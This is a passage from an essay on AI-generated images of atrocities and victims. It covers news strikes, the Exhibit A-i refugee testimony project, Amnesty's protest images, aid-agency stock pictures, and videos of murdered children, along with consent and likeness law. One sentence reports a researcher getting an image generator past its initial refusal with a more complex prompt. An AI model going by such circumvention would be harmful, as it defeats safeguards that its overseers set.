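The Act's duties for users do not apply to someone acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A man who sends his friends a generated image of an air strike therefore does not have to label it, though the company whose tool he used must still mark the file. The owner of a Facebook page that earns money from posts about invented victims probably does have to label them if Europeans see them, even if the owner is outside Europe. Regulators will struggle to fine an anonymous owner in another country, but Meta can stop paying him.

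### Request C, the day after

In request C, a user asks for a picture of a real air strike reported yesterday. Reporters may not yet know how many people died or who carried it out. Editors at the Times confirmed that the Rio Grande photograph was genuine before publishing it, but a model cannot do this for a picture it is about to make.

A model should not produce a photorealistic image of an atrocity in the news, even without blood. OpenAI's ban on convincing fakes of sensitive real events already supports this approach. The fake video from Riyadh supplied footage that people were searching for but that no camera was known to have recorded. A user who only wants to understand the news could create the next such fake by sharing a generated picture with a friend.

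A bare refusal would be a poor answer, because he would probably look on social media next, where the fakes are. A model with web search can do better. If he had asked the day after the Riyadh strike, it might have replied:

> I can't make a realistic picture of the strike, because people could mistake it for a photograph. Missiles hit Riyadh's international airport yesterday and destroyed a Saudia airliner. The Houthis say they fired them. Real photographs show smoke and wreckage, but I haven't found one that shows the moment of impact. One video on X seems to show it, but the video is fake. I can find the news agencies' photographs for you, or draw a simple map of the places named in the reports.

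The answer separates what reporters had confirmed from what the Houthis claimed and offers real photographs. Without web search, the model should say that it can't confirm the strike, not that the strike didn't happen.

A drawing would be safer than a photorealistic picture, but still risky. A drawing of a strike has to show what the missile hit, how many people were there and whether they were soldiers or families, which are often the facts in dispute. Even a map with an arrow showing the missile's path implies who fired it. Viewers may know they are looking at a drawing and still remember twenty bodies in a market, even if investigators later find there were three in a barracks.

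Current rules also do less to ensure that a drawing carries a label. Meta doesn't require labels on pictures that are obviously unreal, and the EU's disclosure duty covers only pictures that would falsely appear authentic. The machine-readable mark may survive, but few people will check a sketch for one. Someone could also feed the drawing into another generator and ask for a photographic version.

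If the user still wants an illustration, the model could draw only what several independent reports agree on, such as a damaged terminal with smoke above it. It should leave out casualties and identifiable people, and put the date and the words "drawn from news reports, not a photograph" inside the picture so that they appear in screenshots. Cropping could still remove the words, so the drawing should not mislead anyone even without them.

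## Picturing what no camera recorded, with and without consent

News agencies usually have photographs of a recent air strike, but many atrocities left no pictures, often because the people responsible kept cameras out. Makhortykh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that generated content could fill gaps in digital memorials where real material is lacking or would endanger victims and their relatives. The case for generating pictures is strongest when the people who were there ask for them.

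### Exhibit A-i

From 2012 Australia sent hundreds of asylum seekers who had arrived by boat to camps on Nauru and on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. Whiteman's *These images aren't real* (2023) reports that few pictures of daily life there exist because the authorities restricted journalists' access and at first banned mobile phones. In 2020 the law firm Maurice Blackburn called for former detainees to join a class action. Fifty came forward, and staff spent more than 300 hours recording their accounts. The firm dropped the class action after Australia's High Court ruled in a similar case that indefinite immigration detention was lawful. According to the firm, almost all the witnesses then urged it to find another way to share their testimony.

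In 2023 the firm published 32 of the statements with 134 generated pictures, in a book and on a website called "Exhibit A-i". ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* describes how an advertising agency made the pictures. Designers used Midjourney to generate rough pictures from a witness's statement. The witness then spent up to a week correcting them with a designer, accompanied by a lawyer the witness had known for years. A photojournalist advised on the project. Jennifer Kanis, who led the case, said the firm chose AI over commissioned artists to give the refugees more control. Saman, an Iranian who spent nine months on Manus Island, thought his pictures came very close to what he had seen.

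The pictures are photorealistic, and some are graphic. One shows a boy who has sewn his mouth shut in protest, another shows a razor blade in a bloody sink, and another shows a body burning face down on gravel. Midjourney's 2025 ban on gore, which had no exception for testimony, would probably have prohibited the image of the sink.

Taking part was hard on the witnesses. One woman, whom the ABA Journal calls Arina, says she was sexually assaulted. During the consultations she had trouble sleeping and sometimes could not breathe properly. She cried for two hours over the first rough versions, and decided that if they affected her so much, they had to accompany her story.

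Recording the statements before anyone generated a picture was a strength of the lawyers' work. Kim Wade, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, told Whiteman that doctored photographs of public events change how people remember those events, even when people are warned that the photographs are edited. A witness who spends a week looking at nearly correct pictures of her own past may be just as suggestible, but a historian can still check each picture against words that the software did not influence.

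Critics mostly worried about what would happen to the pictures outside the book. Hany Farid, the image forensics specialist, said it was a mistake not to mark the pictures themselves. When the Guardian republished some, it identified them as AI-generated but also called them "photographs" in the captions and put camera icons beneath them. The project's makers added to the confusion by uploading the pictures to Shutterstock, where they appeared alongside real photojournalism (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2023). Farid also warned that the same technology can be used to perpetuate lies, and the ABA Journal raised the possibility that officials could generate a milder version of the camps. Viewers could not tell which set of pictures to believe by looking at them and would have to go back to the statements.

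The agency entered the work as documentary photography in the awards run by D&AD, a British design and advertising organisation. The jury president said there was "no way" they would give it an award in that category, because doing so would undermine documentary photographers, and the judges shortlisted it as conceptual photography instead. In *How AI raises new as well as age-old questions about 'documentary' photography*, Havlin also quotes Jess Crombie, who teaches ethics and communications in London and argued that the process matters more than the picture. Crombie said people who lived through the camps may produce something more authentic than an outsider who visits with a camera for a few days.

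Crombie is right about who should control the story, but that control doesn't make a generated picture a record of what happened. The agency called the project the first visual evidence of the detainees' experiences, but the refugee Behrouz Boochani had released a film in 2017 that he shot in the Manus Island camp on a hidden phone. The film is visual evidence, and the statements are evidence too, while the generated pictures illustrate the statements.

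### Pictures that don't look like photographs

Later projects have kept the interviews but changed the style. Domestic Data Streamers' *Synthetic Memories* (2025) describes how a Barcelona studio works with people whose memories are at risk because of dementia, old age or displacement. After an interview of 45 minutes to an hour, a trained team turns the participant's description into prompts. The participant reviews and corrects the picture, keeps a copy and decides whether it can be exhibited. The studio first used general-purpose generators, then trained its own versions on pictures of the relevant places and cultures.

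The studio deliberately makes its pictures blurry, somewhere between an old photograph and a watercolour. It argues that a very realistic picture could distort someone's memory by adding precise details the person never recalled. The blur leaves those details open, and it still works if the caption is lost. Many of the memories are of ordinary life, so the project is better evidence for the method in general than for its use in depicting violence.

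Israel Hayom's *AI brings Holocaust survivors' memories to life in Knesset exhibition* (2024) describes a project much closer to atrocity. Erez Rubinstein, whose grandparents survived the Holocaust, spent hours listening to nine residents of an assisted living facility and used Midjourney to make pictures from their descriptions. Each picture was based on a living survivor's memories, unlike the pictures of invented victims on Facebook. Viewers can't see that difference if somebody copies a picture without the survivor's name.

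Investigators can also help witnesses remember without generating a scene. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, interviewed seven bereaved relatives, survivors and neighbours about the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. The interviewees gave their accounts with the help of a 3D model of the building. The group's *Situated testimony* presents this method. Because the model shows the place and the witness describes what happened there, a viewer can tell the two apart, which is very difficult in a photorealistic picture.

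### Invented faces as protection

Amnesty International published its pictures of the Colombian protests around the time Exhibit A-i appeared. One showed riot police gripping a screaming girl with a Colombian flag. A small line in the bottom-left corner read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence", according to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*. Amnesty put this label on the pictures themselves, which the makers of Exhibit A-i had not done.

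Amnesty had a serious reason for generating the images. In a statement carried by USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors*, it said that protesters who had shown their faces were still at risk. It also said that it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia and had deliberately left flaws in the images so that nobody would mistake them for photographs. Human rights campaigners replied that such images could discredit the people who document abuses. Amnesty deleted the images, saying it did not want the argument to distract from its message.

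The deliberate flaws were a poor safeguard, since someone scrolling on a phone is unlikely to notice the wrong number of fingers. Unlike in the Australian lawyers' project, no individual protester had described the scene in each picture and corrected the result, and photographs of the events already existed. Many protesters had covered their faces, so Amnesty could have protected people by using photographs of those protesters or by blurring the faces of others.

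The defence that invented faces protect real victims from exposure is still strong in some places. Jumbert (2024) points out in *The AI Dilemma* that facial recognition software can now pick out one refugee in a crowd. On its *Freedom of religion and belief* page, Human Rights Myanmar says it uses generated images because photographing abuses would endanger both the photographer and the people shown, and acknowledges that the images may not be factual.

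Protection often isn't the only motive, though. Jumbert describes a Halloween appeal by A Drop in the Ocean, a Norwegian charity working with refugees in Greece. The appeal showed a generated girl, which the charity said was "to protect the real children". But the charity's ordinary photographs already protected people by showing them from behind or at a distance. The generated image added a close-up of a child's face, which a fundraiser wants for reasons other than protection.

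Invented or altered images can also hurt the people they are supposed to help. In *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, Alimardani (2026) writes about women in Iranian prisons who may be sentenced to death. People claiming to defend them circulated real photographs that AI tools had enhanced until they looked artificial, alongside portraits of women who did not exist. Alimardani argues that this made the real prisoners' cases harder to defend.

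### Stock pictures of poverty and abuse

Aid agencies have used generated pictures with much less care. *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies* (Down, 2025) reports that Arsenii Alenichev of the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp has collected more than 100 generated images of extreme poverty from social media campaigns about hunger or sexual violence. They include children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. Stock photo sites sell similar pictures, with captions such as "Photorealistic kid in refugee camp". Alenichev says agencies like them because they are cheap and nobody has to ask for consent.

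In 2023 the Dutch branch of the charity Plan International made a video against child marriage with generated pictures of a pregnant teenager and a girl with a black eye. It said it wanted to protect real girls' privacy and dignity. By 2025 Plan had adopted guidance advising against using AI to depict individual children. A United Nations video about sexual violence in war went further than Plan's video, with generated testimony from a Burundian woman describing how three men raped her in 1993 and left her to die. The UN took the video down after the Guardian asked about it, and conceded that it had mixed real footage with near-real artificial material.

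Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* (2023) defines poverty porn as content that sensationalises or objectifies people in crisis, or solicits pity for them. A generated picture can demean the group it represents even though the people in it aren't real. Residents of the places shown have no chance to say that their street doesn't look like that. *The elephant in the room*, a paper on generated images in global health, argues that such stereotypes predictably result from the real pictures that models were trained on. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* describes how Alenichev encountered them when he asked a generator for Black African doctors treating poor white children. It refused at first. A more complex prompt worked, but in later versions the doctor gradually became white and the children Black.

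Charities staged pictures long before image generators existed. In the 1990s the British housing charity Shelter told real people's stories with footage of others posing for the camera, because it thought showing the people themselves was unethical. Havlin quotes Hamish Crooks, chair of the Association of Photographers, who cites that precedent but warns that a generator trained on poverty porn will produce more of it. The privacy argument also persuades donors less than charities might hope. A study described by the University of East Anglia (UEA) found that donors often reject generated images because they want an authentic witness.

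### Making the dead speak

Some generated pictures show real, named people who have died. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed two-year-old James Bulger. In 2025 his mother, Denise Fergus, asked the British government for a new law after finding videos of him in which an animated child described his own murder in the first person. The BBC's *James Bulger's mum seeks AI law to curb clips of murder victims* found several accounts that posted similar videos of other victims, apparently for clicks and money. In one American video, a generated child says that her killer "stabbed me 14 times all over my body", according to Fox LA's *Social media accounts using AI videos of dead children*.

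Fergus objected to seeing her son talk about his death in these videos and to being unable to get away from the image afterwards. The videos did not deceive her, so a label would not have helped. A script that followed the trial record exactly would not have helped either, because it would still have given a murdered toddler words he never said.

YouTube, TikTok and Instagram removed the videos that the BBC showed them. YouTube's published rules cover content that realistically simulates dead children, or victims of major violent events, describing their death or the violence they suffered. This is one of the few written rules about who is narrating rather than how gory the content is, and a developer could easily adopt it for a text or video model.

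A strict consent rule would prohibit some work that families want. Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents later backed "Unfinished Votes", a video in which a digital version of him urged people to vote for gun control in an election he did not live to see. *Generative artificial intelligence for human rights* (Yavuz and Vermeulen, 2026) defends it as political speech. His parents had as good a claim to speak for him as anyone, but the opinions in the video are their best guess at his, and viewers should know who wrote the script.

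OpenAI faced the same problem with famous people. When it released its Sora video app in autumn 2025, living people could decide whether others could use their likeness, but users could make videos of many historical figures without permission, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Some made Martin Luther King Jr. make monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. On 17 October OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of other historical figures could also opt out. It cited strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said families should ultimately have control. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) also quotes Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz, who asked why developers did not act with the care they would want for their own families.

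An opt-out protects a dead person only if their representatives know about the product and write to the company. King had an estate to do this, but most people who die in a massacre do not, and the offer covered historical figures, not private victims. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app (AP, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026), but any company that offers video generation still has to choose a default for depicting dead people.

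### What the law protects

The law offers ordinary victims little help. In California, heirs control a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death. New York's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* makes people liable for using a dead personality's likeness on goods or in advertising without consent. Since December 2025 the state has also required the heirs' consent for a realistic digital replica in an audiovisual work, according to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*. Legislators wrote these rules largely for performers and celebrities, whose likenesses can earn money.

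A Danish bill would require consent for realistic imitations of anyone and would protect people for 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *Denmark's proposed copyright rules* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, still described it as a proposal in June 2026. According to the IPKat's *Deepfakes*, the drafters set the time limit to spare surviving relatives without restricting free expression forever. Under such a rule, protection for James Bulger would last until the end of 2043, whereas protection for the Jews murdered at Sobibor would have ended by 1993.

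British ministers told the BBC that the Bulger videos already counted as illegal content under the Online Safety Act where an offence had been committed. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, cannot order a platform to remove a particular video. Jemimah Steinfeld of Index on Censorship warned that a further law might catch legitimate videos, a reasonable worry for documentary makers and parents like the Olivers.

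### When the conditions conflict

Disclosure explains little about why some projects were accepted and others condemned. Amnesty labelled its pictures but still withdrew them, while Exhibit A-i was shortlisted without labels on its pictures. Consent and a source for the details explain more of the difference. Consent protects the person depicted and their family, who are hurt even when everyone knows a video is fake. A traceable source, disclosure and a style that is obviously not photographic protect viewers and the historical record, which a family's permission cannot do.

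One person's consent also doesn't cover anyone else in the picture. The Exhibit A-i picture of a burning body illustrates a statement by someone who watched another refugee kill himself. The witness could agree to publish the memory, but the dead man could not agree to be shown. The makers showed him face down, so at least they did not invent a face for his relatives to see.

The Argentine project "IAbuelas" uses photographs of parents to generate adult faces for the babies whom the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 stole from them. The people depicted could not have agreed because nobody knows who they are. TecScience reports that about 300 of the babies remain unidentified and that the portraits are not meant to replace scientific identification. The photographs are real, but they cannot determine a child's face, since children of the same parents look different. A man who sees a portrait that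 doesn't resemble him might wrongly conclude that he isn't one of the missing, so the portraits should be clearly labeled to say that only a proper test can tell him.

Victims who left no family are the hardest case. At Sobibor the Germans often murdered parents, children and cousins together, so there may be nobody to ask. This is a reason to be stricter about sources, though one could argue that a picture then harms no one, and that without a generated face such a child will stay invisible beside the children whose portraits survived. Relatives can notice mistakes as well as give permission. When a Facebook page gave Helena Waterman-de Jong a new face, people could compare it with a real photograph and see that it was wrong. For a child with no photograph and no relatives, the invented face would be the only one, and nobody could correct it.

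In an invented example, a survivor's published testimony mentions a girl in her barracks who wore a man's coat tied with string and hummed at night, and a user asks a model for the girl's portrait. The model could draw the coat and string in charcoal, with the girl turned away, and write the survivor's name and the words "drawn from her testimony" inside the picture. It should not give the girl a face, hair colour or name that the survivor didn't mention. It should also tell the user which parts came from the testimony and which it made up, such as the bunk behind her. If the only record is a name and a date on a transport list, there is nothing to draw, and the model can set out the name, date and place.
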